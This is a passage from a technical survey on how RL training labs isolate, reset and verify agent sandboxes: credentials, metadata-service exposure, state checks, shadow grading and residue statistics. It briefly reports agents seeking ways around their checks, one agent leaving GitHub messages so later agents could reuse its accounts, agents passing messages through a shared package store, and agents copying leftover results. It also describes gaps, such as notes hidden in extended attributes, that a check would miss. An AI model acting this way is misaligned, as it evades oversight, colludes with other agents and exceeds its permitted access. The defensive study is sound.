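By default, Kubernetes gives each pod a service-account token, which programs can use to send requests to the cluster. Sandman's pods have no such token. The training job runs outside the sandboxes and uses its own account to create and delete them, so an agent can't find that account's token by searching its own container.

The metadata service was less well protected. On AWS, a program can get the credentials for a machine's role by requesting a session token from the metadata service, then using that token to request the credentials. AWS lets operators limit how many network hops the reply containing the token may travel. A limit of 1 normally keeps the reply from reaching a container with its own network, but the machines at Amazon had a limit of 2.

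Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes without outbound network rules could obtain the session token. The first two of their four production campaigns created about 293,000 sandboxes, 9% of the total, without such rules. In the later two, every sandbox had rules that blocked outgoing traffic, including requests to the metadata service.

The researchers deliberately did not test access to the credentials themselves. They therefore established that the first step was possible, but not whether any agent took it or what an agent could have gained. Any damage would have depended on the permissions of the machine's role.

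All four campaigns started a new pod for every sandbox, but this gave no protection here because a new pod on the same machine could make the same request as the old one.

The network rules work because a separate setup container installs them, and the agent's container cannot change them even though its code runs as root. In tests that created one sandbox at a time, these rules and a second set for incoming connections raised the median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. The hop limit is still 2, so workloads without the rules remain exposed.

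Operators also need to confirm that the rules blocking outbound access are in place. In one live check, all six pods labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because Sandman, the program that created them, had applied the label without installing the rules. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the rules.

Sandman also issues a separate token for each sandbox, and the sandbox's command server now rejects requests without it, except health checks. In earlier deployments, an unrelated pod could send commands to a sandbox without any credential, and could have changed the reward by sending them to a grading sandbox. Replacing the sandbox makes its token useless, since no other sandbox accepts it. If the operator recycles the pod instead, the token probably stays the same from one grading to the next.

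Even this protection was incomplete at first. In one experiment, the trainer created a pod directly whenever the pool returned certain errors, and those pods had no token. They handled 2,361 gradings, or 4.3% of the total in that arm.

### Identity and credentials in LinkedIn's warm pods

One advantage of a warm pod at LinkedIn is that it skips the credential fetch at startup, which takes at least 8.5 seconds for one pod in ten.

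Goyal and colleagues don't list removing or renewing these credentials among the steps in Firepool's reset. A recycled pod therefore probably keeps them from job to job, unless some other program renews them. If they expire while the pod is in use, a later job could fail for reasons unrelated to its code. If they don't expire, every job on the pod can use the same access.

A prewarmed pod fetches its credentials before the broker assigns it to a caller, so the credentials can't be specific to that caller and presumably identify the pod or the platform. This is harmless if they only let the pod mount storage or report its status, but not if they give access to data that only some callers should see.

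Firepool handles the caller's identity separately. Its broker checks the caller's token and adds the verified identity to the job. The token does not have to enter the pod for this, so the next job has no copy to find. The broker caches recent checks, which reduces the time per check from 47 to 6.6 microseconds, but a revoked token can still be accepted until its cache entry expires.

Callers can still bring secrets of their own, such as a key in a job's code package. The reset deletes the package, but a copy that the job saved in the home directory may remain. Firepool reuses a pod only for its last caller, which should keep that copy from other teams but not from later episodes of the same trainer.

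### Evidence from public images and build machines

The best measurements of secrets in images come from outside AI training. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) scanned 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the main public store of container images, and from thousands of private registries. It found secrets in 8.5% of the images, including 52,107 private keys and 3,158 secrets for online services. Many of the keys were still in use, and internet scans found 275,269 servers that relied on the leaked keys.

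That rate does not transfer directly to training, because public images come from many kinds of builders, while a lab may prepare its task images with one automated process that never handles a secret. But training images often start from public ones and can inherit any secrets in them. A mistake in the lab's own process could also put the same token in every image it builds. Even a rate of 0.1% among DeepSeek's 11,266 base images would mean about 11 with a secret, and every sandbox started from one of those images would contain its secret.

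GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for building and testing code, runs jobs on machines called runners. Each job on GitHub's standard hosted runners gets a new virtual machine, but customers can also connect their own machines and use them for many jobs. GitHub warns that these machines may not start clean and that untrusted code can compromise them persistently. It advises against using them with public repositories, where a stranger can propose code that the runner then executes. Customers can register a runner for a single job, but GitHub cautions that reusing the underlying hardware can still expose information from earlier jobs.

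This is security advice, not a measurement, so it doesn't show how often this happens in training. Build machines and training machines both run code that nobody has reviewed. But a build machine often needs valuable credentials, for example to publish a release, while a typical coding task needs none, so the advice applies most strongly to training tasks that give agents access to real services.

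### Credentials for a single episode

When a task does need a credential, the operator can issue a new one at the start of each episode, restrict it to that task and revoke it at the end. An expiry time is a backup in case revocation fails. GitHub similarly creates a token for each job, and the token expires when the job finishes or after at most 24 hours. Firepool can give a pod a short-lived link to download one code package, so the pod doesn't need a password for the whole package store.

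Separate credentials also help when two attempts overlap. If Firepool's broker loses contact with a pod during a network failure, it may start the job again while the first attempt is still running. With one credential per attempt, the operator could revoke the first attempt's access without interrupting the second.

When to issue a token depends on how the sandbox starts. If the trainer restores a memory snapshot, it has to issue tokens after the restore, as with other values that clones should not share. A prewarmed pod should get its token when the job arrives, but this brings back some of the wait that prewarming removes. A 5-second fetch would take longer than many of LinkedIn's tool calls.

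Choosing a token's lifetime is also difficult because episodes vary in length. If a token lasts two hours and the episode takes 17 minutes, a failed revocation leaves the token valid for another 103 minutes. A 20-minute token would reduce this to 3 minutes, but longer episodes would fail unless a program outside the sandbox renewed the token. If the trainer treats such a failure as a wrong answer, the policy gets a reward of zero for a failure caused by the expired token.

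The service that issues the tokens becomes another shared dependency. A job with 32,000 sandboxes needs 32,000 tokens, possibly within a few minutes, and an outage could stop all of its episodes at once.

Giving a credential a short lifetime does not prevent misuse during the episode or undo its effects. An agent with permission to upload packages can quickly leave one for later agents. Permissions therefore matter as much as expiry time. A download token should not allow uploads, and no episode's token should be able to create other credentials.

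For many tasks, the operator can keep the credential out of the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox receives the agent's request, adds the credential and forwards the request to the service. The agent then has no credential to copy, but it can still make any request the proxy allows, so the proxy needs permissions as narrow as those a token would need.

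## How a reset can be verified

An operator can check that a token no longer works by trying to use it. Checking a whole sandbox is harder, because a leftover could be in any file, process or setting. Some operators compare the used sandbox with a record of how it started. Others run tests with known results and check whether the results differ. Because these methods examine different things, each can miss a leftover that another would find.

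### Sandman's state check

Amazon's optional pool of recycled grading pods relies on a comparison with the starting state. Yan and colleagues built it into the small server program that runs in every Sandman pod. It works as follows:

1. When the pod starts, the program records selected files, settings and processes. This takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds and at most 64 MiB.
2. After a grading, the program compares the pod with the record.
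3. If it finds differences, it restores the recorded files and settings and kills any extra processes.
4. It compares the pod with the record again.
5. If the restore failed or a difference remains, the pool deletes the pod. Otherwise the pod can serve another grading.

Let S₀ be the pod's state at startup, S′ its state after the restore, and f(S) the items that the program records from a state S. The pool keeps the pod if

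f(S′) = f(S₀).

Two states can agree on every recorded item and still differ elsewhere, so the value of the check depends on what f includes. Yan and colleagues chose the items by observing what test runs changed. Their description implies the following coverage:

| What an earlier grading left | Does the default check compare it? |
|---|---|
| New git hook or changed repository setting | yes |
| Upgraded `requests` library | yes, because the package's version record changes |
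| Server still running | yes |
| Different time zone or environment variable | yes |
| New line in a settings file in the home directory | only if that file is on the list |
| Line edited by hand several folders down in an installed library | no, unless the operator turns on a deeper mode |
| File in shared memory | no, unless the operator turns on a deeper mode |
| Changed folder permissions, access lists or extended attributes | no |
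| Package uploaded to a shared mirror | no, because it is outside the pod |

Extended attributes are labels that a program can attach to a file without changing its contents. An agent could store a short note in one, and the check would not find it. The check can also miss changes to installed libraries, and this gap is more likely to cause trouble by accident. If a program edits library code directly instead of using `pip`, the version record stays the same and the pod passes.

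The list is also based on what test runs change. An agent working interactively changes many more things, so the list would probably be too short for recycling the agents' own sandboxes.

The check can also reject a harmless pod. If a test run rebuilds a compiled file, the new copy may behave identically but contain different bytes. Such differences often prevented pod reuse on SWE-Gym, a set of software tasks for training.

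Across Amazon's studies, the median check took between 0.23 and 0.51 seconds. The pool runs the check after grading finishes, so it does not add to the next request's wait. Even 0.51 seconds is about an eighth of the 4.1 seconds a new pod typically needs when its image is already on the machine. Firepool's reset is faster still, but it mainly confirms that the old job's processes are gone.

Comparing the state can also reveal mistakes in ordinary cleanup. When a command times out, Sandman's program kills the command's process group. A process that has started its own session is no longer in that group, so it survives. In a test of this case, the state check found the surviving process and the restore killed it.

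### The three-arm test

To test the check, Yan and colleagues deliberately left harmful residue in pods. They graded real patches for 86 tasks under three conditions that differed only in how they treated the pod, with 787 gradings in each. One condition used a plain reset between gradings, and another used the checked reset. The third presumably used a new pod for every grading, which would supply the correct results for comparison.

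The plain reset led to 64 wrong results, including all 60 gradings done after residue was planted. Unreliable tests or residue from real patches may have caused the other four. The checked reset led to no wrong results.

The planted residue changed the result every time under a plain reset but never under the checked reset, so the checked reset must have removed it or caused the pool to replace the pod. The checked-reset runs alone would not have ruled out that the residue was harmless.

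A count of zero does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Let p be the share of tasks on which the checked reset would give a wrong result in a test like this one. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all 86 come out clean is (1 − p)⁸⁶. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁸⁶ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/86) ≈ 0.034

The true share could therefore be as high as 3.4%, which would be three tasks in a training set of 88.

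Putting 787 into the formula instead of 86 gives a bound of 0.38%, but this would overstate the evidence. Each task was graded about nine times, always with the same image, repository and tests. If the check misses a file that matters for a task, it will probably miss it every time that task is graded. Repeated gradings add some information, but much less than new tasks would. Yan and colleagues therefore give the bound per task.

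The bound also applies only to residue similar to what Yan and colleagues planted. For example, the default check could miss a file in shared memory no matter how many tasks the test included. They say that their tests do not establish complete coverage.

### How many clean trials are enough

The same reasoning shows how large a test has to be. Suppose each reset fails independently with probability p. To exclude that rate with 95% confidence, an operator needs enough trials that an unbroken run of clean resets would have at most a 5% chance:

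n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Amazon's training runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes each. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a run of that size would contain two or three failed resets if every sandbox were recycled.

Most published tests are far smaller. In five trials, all successful, Goyal and colleagues planted residue that Firepool could not remove. By the formula, those trials exclude only failure rates above 45%. Yan, Jiao and colleagues ran 100 stress trials of CUA-Sandbox, all clean, which exclude rates above about 3%. Both tests are useful for showing that a mechanism works at all, but they cannot show that it fails rarely enough for a run with tens of thousands of episodes.

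The formula assumes that the check detects every failure. If it detects only a share d of them, p has to be replaced by p × d. An operator whose check detects half of all failures needs about 60,000 clean trials to exclude a failure rate of one in 10,000. If the check does not cover the place where the residue is, d is zero and no number of trials is enough.

Trials also have to resemble real use. Thirty thousand successful resets of one image after the same harmless command would be weak evidence that a reset works after an agent compiles software in a different image. An operator can learn more from the same number of trials by spreading them over many tasks and replaying recorded agent sessions before each reset.

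The pod time required depends on what each trial involves. At half a second each, 30,000 state checks take about four hours. If each trial instead runs a two-minute test suite, 30,000 trials take 1,000 hours.

### Planted markers

An operator can test a reset by leaving markers, which are harmless pieces of data, in a sandbox and checking whether they survive. The markers can be random strings, with a different one written in each place where state might persist: the repository, the home directory, shared memory, an environment variable, the memory of a background process, and the package mirror. After the reset, the operator searches for all the strings. Any string that remains identifies the place that the reset missed and the episode that left it. Searching from a second sandbox at the same time can reveal storage that the sandboxes share.

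The markers must go in places that the reset's author did not choose. Otherwise the test checks only whether the reset does what its author intended. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) illustrates the difference with agents restored from saved states. The researchers restored five copies of each snapshot and compared their SHA-256 hashes. All 144 comparisons, covering 108 distinct states, passed. If each distinct state is counted once, as with Amazon's tasks, this result excludes failure rates above about 2.7%.

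They then tested whether the comparison could detect small changes. In each of 15 saved states, they raised a counter, altered one cell of a grid, and dropped the last message. The comparison detected all 45 changes. But they changed only data that the snapshot already contained, and they write that such a test "cannot, by construction, detect omitted state". If the snapshot had left out a database, all five copies could have shared that database and still had matching hashes.

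A search for marker strings can also miss files an agent deleted or permissions it changed, because the search only detects added text. An operator can cover these cases by deliberately making such changes, such as deleting a test file, and checking that the reset reverses them. Markers should stay out of real training episodes, because a forgotten marker would itself be residue.

An operator can also have an agent do the searching. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes coding tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a deleted part of a project. Before training, another agent tries to recover the solution without doing the work, by searching compiled files, caches, installed copies of the project, and anything left behind by the agents that built the environment. The researchers run this search on new environments, but an operator could also run it on a recycled one. Finding nothing is weaker evidence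 than finding a solution, because the policy may later become better at searching than the agent that did the check.

### Known-good and empty patches

Many developers check a coding task by confirming that the reference solution passes the tests and an empty patch fails them. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes running this check in new sandboxes on large public task collections. The company kept 4,522 of 4,578 tasks in one collection but only 2,232 of 4,703 in another. The reasons for dropping tasks included broken images, unreliable tests, and tests that passed with no edits.

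An operator can test a reset by grading the reference solution, resetting the environment, and then grading the empty patch in the same environment. If the empty patch passes, part of the solution may have survived the reset. The operator then resets the environment again and regrades the reference solution. If the solution now fails, the reset may have left something harmful behind or deleted something the tests need.

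A test of a reset has to use the same environment throughout. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating terminal tasks, grades the untouched state and the reference solution in separate clean containers so that neither can affect the other. This is the right choice for checking a task, but it cannot test a reset because no container is reused.

Sandman's check before training can do both. It requires the reference solution to pass twice and the empty patch to fail twice in new pods, and it repeats this in recycled pods if the operator has turned on reuse. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 pod-hours per task, or roughly 5 to 12 pod-hours for 88 tasks.

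Testing a reset with an empty patch and the reference solution can miss leaked information, which is the largest gap in this method. Suppose an agent fixes the web client and saves an explanation of the fix in a temporary folder, and the reset doesn't delete the file. The empty patch still fails and the reference solution still passes, because the tests never read the explanation, but the next agent might read it and copy the fix. Only a check that examines the files, or an agent that searches them, could find this leak.

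Testing with two known patches also checks only part of the environment. Yan and colleagues found that some agents' patches installed substitute packages, and whether those patches passed depended on which user account ran the tests. The reference solutions did not install such packages, so grading the reference solutions would not have revealed this dependence on the account.

Tests leave residue of their own, such as caches and temporary files. Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox to save a checkpoint before running tests during a search and restore it after getting the result. This prevents one test run from affecting the next, at least for the files and processes that DeltaBox manages.

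Retries can hide an incomplete reset. Prime Intellect retried failed reference solutions up to ten times to separate tests that sometimes fail from tasks that never work. If the first run used a recycled environment, a retry in a new sandbox may succeed because the residue is gone. The operator should therefore keep the first result and treat the difference as a possible sign of an incomplete reset.

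### Shadow grading

In shadow grading, the operator grades an agent's patch in a recycled environment, then grades it again with the same tests in a new one. If the results differ, residue in the recycled environment may have changed the first result.

Unreliable tests also produce differences, so the operator needs to know how often two new environments disagree. In one training comparison, Yan and colleagues shadowed every grading from a recycled pod and 30% of gradings from previously unused pods. If recycled pods disagree with their shadows more often than unused ones do, residue is a likely cause.

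The method compares the final results directly and needs no list of files or settings. It can catch an upgraded library, a leftover server or a cause that nobody thought of, as long as it changes the result. But it has three kinds of blind spot:

- Both environments may have the same fault, for example because they started from the same defective image.
- The residue may be harmless for this patch but change the result of the next one.
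- The agent may have used leaked information while writing the patch. If it copied a correct solution from an earlier episode, the patch passes in both environments.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of a complete reset when residue would not affect the tasks' results. In another of Amazon's comparisons, none of the tasks was known to give a different result in a recycled pod, so Yan and colleagues did not conclude from that comparison that the state check was necessary.

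Shadowing every result requires a new environment each time, which is what recycling was meant to avoid. In the study with 30% sampling of unused pods, Amazon's sandboxes peaked at 901 including shadows, while the training runs' own pods peaked at 712. An operator can use fewer new environments by shadowing a random sample, but the test then takes longer. If 30% of gradings have shadows, collecting 30,000 comparisons takes about 100,000 gradings.

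### Retiring a pod after a contradictory result

Some comparisons require no extra grading, because a training run may grade the same patch more than once. Sandman's rule for retiring pods with missing or contradictory results uses these repeats, and the earlier result can come from any pod.

This rule retired two of three faulty pods early, but it also retired three healthy pods after unreliable tests gave different results. It could not catch faults when the pool had no earlier result for the same patch, which is common when agents write new code in every episode.

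Retiring a healthy pod requires only one replacement, so false alarms are acceptable if they are rare. Yan and colleagues applied the rule to a record of 69,812 gradings. It would have prevented three wrong rewards from recycled pods and increased the number of pods created for SWE-Gym tasks by 0.12%. A stricter rule retired 135 healthy pods and increased pod creation by 18.7%, which would cancel much of the benefit of recycling.

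A contradiction does not show which pod was faulty. It may have been the earlier one, whose reward may already have influenced the policy. The operator could find out by grading the patch again in a new pod.

### Settings, images and processes

Some checks confirm only one part of the starting state. Before grading, a probe in Sandman's pod reads the network access, CPU cores, CPU quota, memory limit, user account, time limit, time zone and Python's hash seed (which can change the order of items in a set). It compares them with the values the job declared.

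These settings can change a reward even if every file is correct. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference solutions under different conditions, and 15 changed between pass and fail, including 11 that depended on network access. On SWE-Gym, 22 tasks ran out of memory with 8 GiB but passed with 16. The probe found this mismatch between 8 and 16 GiB in 116 of 7,514 stored readings. When the researchers deliberately declared wrong time limits and hash seeds for 240 pods, the probe refused them all. The probe cannot verify a setting that it cannot read or that the job did not declare.

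An image digest confirms that a container started from the intended image. It cannot reveal residue, because a used container has the same image digest as a new one.

A record of running processes needs to include more than their ID numbers. R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks, keeps its grading tests in a folder that agents can read. A pull request (a proposed code change) for Prime Intellect's `verifiers` library moves the tests out of the sandbox before the agent starts and brings them back for grading. If the agent has left a program running, that program could then read or alter the tests.

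Before the agent starts, the proposed code records the process ID and start time of each running process. After the agent stops, the code kills any processes the agent left running before it restores the tests.

The start time matters because Linux reuses process numbers, a problem that Guo and colleagues also describe for CRIU's checkpoints. Without the start time, a program that the agent started could get the number of an original process that had exited, and the cleanup would leave it running as part of the original environment.

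This record can miss changes to a process that was running before the agent started, because the process keeps its number and start time even if the agent changes the process's memory or gives it new instructions. If the agent can control such a process, the operator should restart it before grading or grade in a different sandbox. Prime Intellect plans to move to separate grading sandboxes because it regards hiding the tests as a mitigation, not a guarantee.

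### Why a check against a bad baseline passes

A reset check compares the restored environment with a baseline, a record assumed to be correct. If the environment was already faulty when the operator recorded the baseline, a perfect restore reproduces the fault and the comparison shows no difference. In the notation above, f(S′) equals f(S₀), but S₀ is not the intended starting state.

Amazon's pool could keep reusing a pod that was defective from the start because comparing the pod with its own startup record gave no reason to reject it. The pool deleted the pod before Yan and colleagues could inspect it. Keeping a copy of suspicious pods would make such faults easier to explain.

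A comparison can also be useless because both sides come from the same source. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a plan to check 240 files against a list of expected hashes. One checker computed the expected hash from text it had loaded, then hashed the same text again, so the two hashes always matched, even if someone had changed the files it was supposed to inspect. A reset check would have the same flaw if it recorded its baseline after an episode instead of before it.

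The record can also become wrong during use. Sandman's program runs in the same container as the graded code, which runs as root and could in principle alter the record or the program that reads it. Yan and colleagues designed the check to catch what ordinary test runs leave behind, and it is a reasonable safeguard for that purpose. If a policy looks for ways around its checks, as some agents at DeepSeek did, the operator should keep the record outside the sandbox and inspect the disk from there.

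An operator can find some bad baselines by comparing several environments started from the same image. If nine pods have matching records at startup and the tenth differs, the tenth needs inspection. This would catch a fault that arose in one pod and affected a recorded item, but not a fault in the image, because all ten pods would share it.

To find faults in the image, the operator has to compare the environment with what the task requires. Running the tests with a known-good patch and with an empty patch does this for behaviour that the tests cover. CodeMidas grades the starting state twice and the reference solution four times, and accepts a task only if all six results are as expected. Repeating the grading also helps reveal unreliable tests.

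How the image was built also affects the risk. Huang and colleagues at DeepSeek remove leftovers before saving an environment, and FACET repeats the entire build and both checks after every repair. FACET never accepts a task from a container that someone has repaired by hand, because the container may include a change that is missing from the build instructions. An operator can apply the same rule to recycled environments by making the baseline in a newly built environment that has not yet served a job.

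## How often state has been found to survive

A lab needs three numbers to work out how many of its episodes residue has affected:

- *u*, the share of episodes that start in a reused environment
- *r*, the share of those episodes in which residue remains after the reset
- *c*, the share of episodes with residue in which the residue changes the outcome, for example from pass to fail

The share of all episodes with a changed outcome is then

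u × r × c.

If one factor is unknown, the product is too. Take an illustrative run with invented numbers: 10,000 episodes, half of them in reused environments (u = 0.5), with residue remaining in a tenth of those (r = 0.1). That makes 500 episodes with residue. The number of changed outcomes depends entirely on c:

| c | Changed outcomes in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 |
| 2% | 10 |
| 20% | 100 |
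| 100% | 500 |

All three numbers also have to come from the same system and similar tasks, because multiplying one lab's r by another lab's c gives a figure that doesn't apply to either lab.

No lab appears to have published all three for the sandboxes its agents work in. Amazon comes closest, but only for grading.

### How many environments serve again

Yan and colleagues ran all 3.13 million sandboxes in Amazon's four production campaigns with reuse turned off, so u was zero and no state left inside a sandbox could reach a later one.

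In a smaller validation run on 21 tasks, the pool handed out grading pods 789 times, and 348 of those times (44%) the pod was recycled. The pool created 891 pods but used only 441 of them, so each used pod served 1.8 gradings on average, far below the limit of eight reuses.

Figures for warm starts, such as Firepool's 94.7%, can't stand in for u because they include pods that no job had used.

Phones are close to the other extreme. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training on mobile devices, where a complete reset takes several minutes. After each episode, the system only returns the phone to its home screen, so changed files and clipboard contents may still be there for the next one. Only the first episode after a complete reset runs on a clean phone. The researchers accept this as practice for messy real devices, but they reset the phones completely from time to time because leftover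 state could make some tasks trivial. For instance, a task to create a folder is already done if an earlier agent created it.

### What Sandman's checks counted

The largest published counts come from the state check on Amazon's recycled grading pods:

| Task set | Checks | Checks after which the pool needed a new pod | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 64,199 | 8 | 0.012% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,505 | 593 | 23.7% |

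The last column counts the pods that the check could not return to use, which is not the same as r. If a test run left a server running and the restore killed it, the pod went back into the pool and is not counted. The column also omits pods with residue in places that the check never examines, but the 593 include pods with harmless differences, such as recompiled files.

The 593 pods also never served another grading, since the pool deletes any pod it can't restore. A high share in this table means that pods often couldn't be reused. The table doesn't measure how many pods carried unnoticed residue into another grading, and that number could be high or low in either row.

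The two shares differ by a factor of about 1,900. Yan and colleagues attribute most of the SWE-Gym cases to build artifacts (files produced by a project's build process) and changes to package records. Some Python projects have parts that must be compiled, and a test procedure that rebuilds or reinstalls such a project changes files every time, even if the agent's patch is one line long. A suite that only imports existing code leaves much less behind. This difference probably explains most of the gap, although there is no published breakdown by project to confirm it.

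Repeated tasks may widen the gap further. A test procedure that rebuilds the project does so every time its task is graded, so a few such tasks could account for many of the 593 cases. The low figure also involves repetition. Amazon's two long training comparisons with recycled pods used 86 tasks each, so many of the 64,199 checks must have followed the same few test suites. Neither rate is a reliable estimate for a lab with different tasks.

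### What shadow grading found

Shadow grading measures r × c, the share of recycled gradings in which residue was present and changed the result. Each disagreement that nothing else explains counts as one such case, so r and c don't need to be known separately.

In the training comparison that tested reuse, Yan and colleagues found that 3,642 of 3,646 gradings in recycled pods agreed with their shadows, as did all 2,103 gradings in previously unused pods. They traced none of the four disagreements to residue. Three came from a single pod with an unexplained fault in pytest, the program that runs the tests, and one came from a flaky (unreliable) test.

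The four disagreements on recycled pods, against none on other pods, are weak evidence against recycling. Recycled pods supplied 63% of shadowed gradings. If both kinds of pod disagreed equally often, all four disagreements would fall on recycled pods about 16% of the time (0.634⁴). Counting the faulty pod's disagreements as one event leaves two events, and both would fall on recycled pods 40% of the time.

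If every grading were independent, finding no residue-related changes in 3,646 gradings would rule out a value of r × c above about 0.08%. Combined with the 44% reuse in the validation run, that would be fewer than four changed results per 10,000 gradings. This calculation is optimistic because the gradings covered only 86 tasks and the 44% comes from a different run. It also applies only to grading pods that had passed the state check, not to pods that an operator merely cleans or to the sandboxes where agents work.

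A later comparison produced four more disagreements, all involving flaky tests. One occurred in a pod that no job had used before, so some disagreement is normal even without reuse.

The pod with the pytest fault is probably the defective pod described earlier, which gave four patches a wrong score of zero. The counts match, since there was one grading on the pod's first use and three after reuse, and shadows revealed the last three. The fault was there before any job had used the pod, so it was not residue.

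Reuse doesn't necessarily increase the average number of errors from such defects. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one new pod in 10,000 is defective. With single-use pods, 30,000 gradings need 30,000 pods. On average three are defective, so three patches get a wrong result. If each pod serves four gradings, the same work needs only 7,500 pods. On average 0.75 of them are defective, but each spoils four gradings, so the expected total is still three. However, reuse makes the errors come in clusters, and all the errors in a cluster fall on the same task because each pod serves only one image.

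### Changed results that have nothing to do with residue

The same patch can also pass in one new environment and fail in another. This happened with 15 (3%) of Amazon's 500 reference patches for SWE-bench Verified. Yan and colleagues graded each patch twice under 16 combinations of eight settings. Seven of these are settings that Sandman's probe reads before grading, and the eighth is the size of shared memory.

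Eleven patches depended on network access and four on CPU limits. Another 481 tasks had stable results, two were flaky, and two failed consistently because of their images. In a separate survey of 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks, 115 (4.8%, interval 4.0 to 5.7%) depended on the settings, though chance variation between repeats may explain four of those.

These are shares of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the shadow results, which count gradings. A task that fails without network access gives the same result every time if the network setting never changes. But these shares show how easily someone could blame residue for a difference that has another cause. For example, an early version of Sandman's pool built its ready pods without the CPU and memory that the job had requested. The team caught this before its measured runs. Otherwise, a test suite that needs a lot of memory might have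 failed in pods from the pool and passed in pods created on demand, and it would have been natural to suspect recycling.

A shadow pod needs the same settings as the pod it checks. Shadowing some previously unused pods from the same pool also helps, because a fault in how the pool builds its pods would show up in them too.

Flaky tests are harder to exclude in advance. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) estimated that it takes about 170 runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, flakiness unrelated to test order. Sandman's check before training runs the reference patch twice, so it will miss many tests that fail only occasionally. Those tests can then appear as shadow disagreements.

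### A comparison: tests that depend on their order

Software engineers have studied a similar problem in test suites for years. Most suites run tests one after another without resetting everything in between, so one test can leave state that changes the result of the next. A test is order-dependent if it passes in one order and fails in another.

Gruber and colleagues ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects 400 times, half of the time in a fixed order and half in random orders. They found 7,571 flaky tests (0.86%), and 4,461 of these were order-dependent. They then ran the order-dependent tests alone to see what each one needed:

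| Type of order-dependent test | Number | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Victim: passes alone, fails after certain other tests | 3,168 | 0.36% |
| Brittle: fails alone, passes after certain other tests | 738 | 0.08% |
| Not classified | 555 | 0.06% |

A victim is a test that fails because of state another test left behind, while a brittle test passes only because of such state. Both have counterparts in agent training, where leftover state can make correct code fail or let a task succeed that would have failed from a clean start.

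A reused container can expose a victim even if the test order never changes. Suppose test A checks that a folder is empty, and test B then writes a file there. Both pass in a new container. If the operator runs the suite again in that container without removing the file, A fails because B's file is still there.

Leftover state can affect the next episode only if it outlasts the test process. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reports 55 order-dependent tests among 6,398, in 10 of 81 projects. Of these, 42 shared mocks, which are stand-ins for real functions that a test sets up in memory. Mocks disappear when the test process ends, so a recycled container wouldn't pass them on. The other 13 (0.2% of all tests) shared files, which can survive until the next episode.

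The share of affected gradings could be much higher than the share of affected tests, since one failed test can make a whole patch fail. If the Python victims were spread evenly, about 30% of suites with 100 tests would contain at least one, but all the flaky tests that Gruber and colleagues found were in 4.5% of the projects. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular project. Sandman's two task sets differ in a similar way.

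These studies roughly show what happens with no reset between tests, which is a worse starting point than a recycled pod that has passed a state check. They also cover state that ordinary tests leave behind by accident. An agent that spends many minutes installing packages, changing settings and starting servers would probably leave more.

The Python study also suggests a way to recognise faulty machines. Gruber and colleagues split their runs into batches of 20, each on a single machine, and attributed a test's flakiness to the infrastructure if its result changed only between batches. They found 2,158 such tests, 28% of the flaky ones. An operator could look for the same pattern across pods. If a patch always fails in one pod and always passes in others, the pod is a more likely cause than a flaky test. Residue could produce the same pattern, so the operator would still have to inspect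 the pod.

### Other labs, and other kinds of state

Labs may know that state crosses between episodes without counting how often. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, on servers that handle many episodes. The training system sets an episode aside if it attributes a failure to the server rather than the agent, and its list of such failures includes state corruption that crosses between episodes. The researchers did not log how many episodes the system set aside, so they can't give a rate. They describe the attribution as a heuristic and know of no exact method when an agent can run any code among the environment's own processes.

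Public documentation of benchmarks has a similar gap. Of the ten protocols that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed, eight state explicitly what they reset or deliberately keep, but only three give explicit evidence that runs are separate. The other seven describe a reset or a fresh start without fully explaining what it covers or how anyone confirmed that it worked. These counts measure what the benchmarks document, not how often their resets fail. A single reviewer judged the documents, and the ten protocols are not a representative sample.

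For files, the evidence from agents consists of individual cases. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, one agent found a folder from a previous run and copied about 6 MB of finished results that other agents had to compute from scratch. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes a related case involving memory instead of files. KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write programs for GPUs, left the correct answers in GPU memory, where a submitted program could get them by reading beyond its own data. Both cases show that leftovers can be useful to an agent, but neither includes a count of how many resets left something behind.

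There is no published survival rate for installed tools. Package changes were one of the two main reasons SWE-Gym pods could not be reused, but Yan and colleagues do not report them separately from build artifacts. Their figures also come from grading, where only the tests and the patch can install anything. Agents working on a task often install tools deliberately, so the rate in agents' sandboxes could be quite different.

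Credentials have no published survival rate either. The 8.5% of public container images with secrets, mentioned earlier, measures what image builders left behind, not what survived a reset. The clearest case of agents reusing access comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with internet access in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. Each agent worked in a virtual machine, but resetting those machines could not have removed anything from GitHub. AISI's count of 10 runs with unsanctioned actions covers all such actions, not only the reuse of another agent's leftovers.

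Redwood Research's figures on the OpenAI incident imply that between 1 and 12% of the agents exchanged messages through a shared package store, but they don't measure how often state survived a reset.

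## What surviving state does to rewards and learned behaviour

Surviving state can harm training by making a reward wrong, for example when a leftover process breaks a test. It can also change what the policy learns to do, for example when an agent is rewarded for copying an old solution.

### One wrong result in a group of eight

Suppose a GRPO group contains eight attempts at a task, as Amazon's groups did, and each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. GRPO scores the attempts relative to one another by converting each reward rᵢ into an advantage,

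Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

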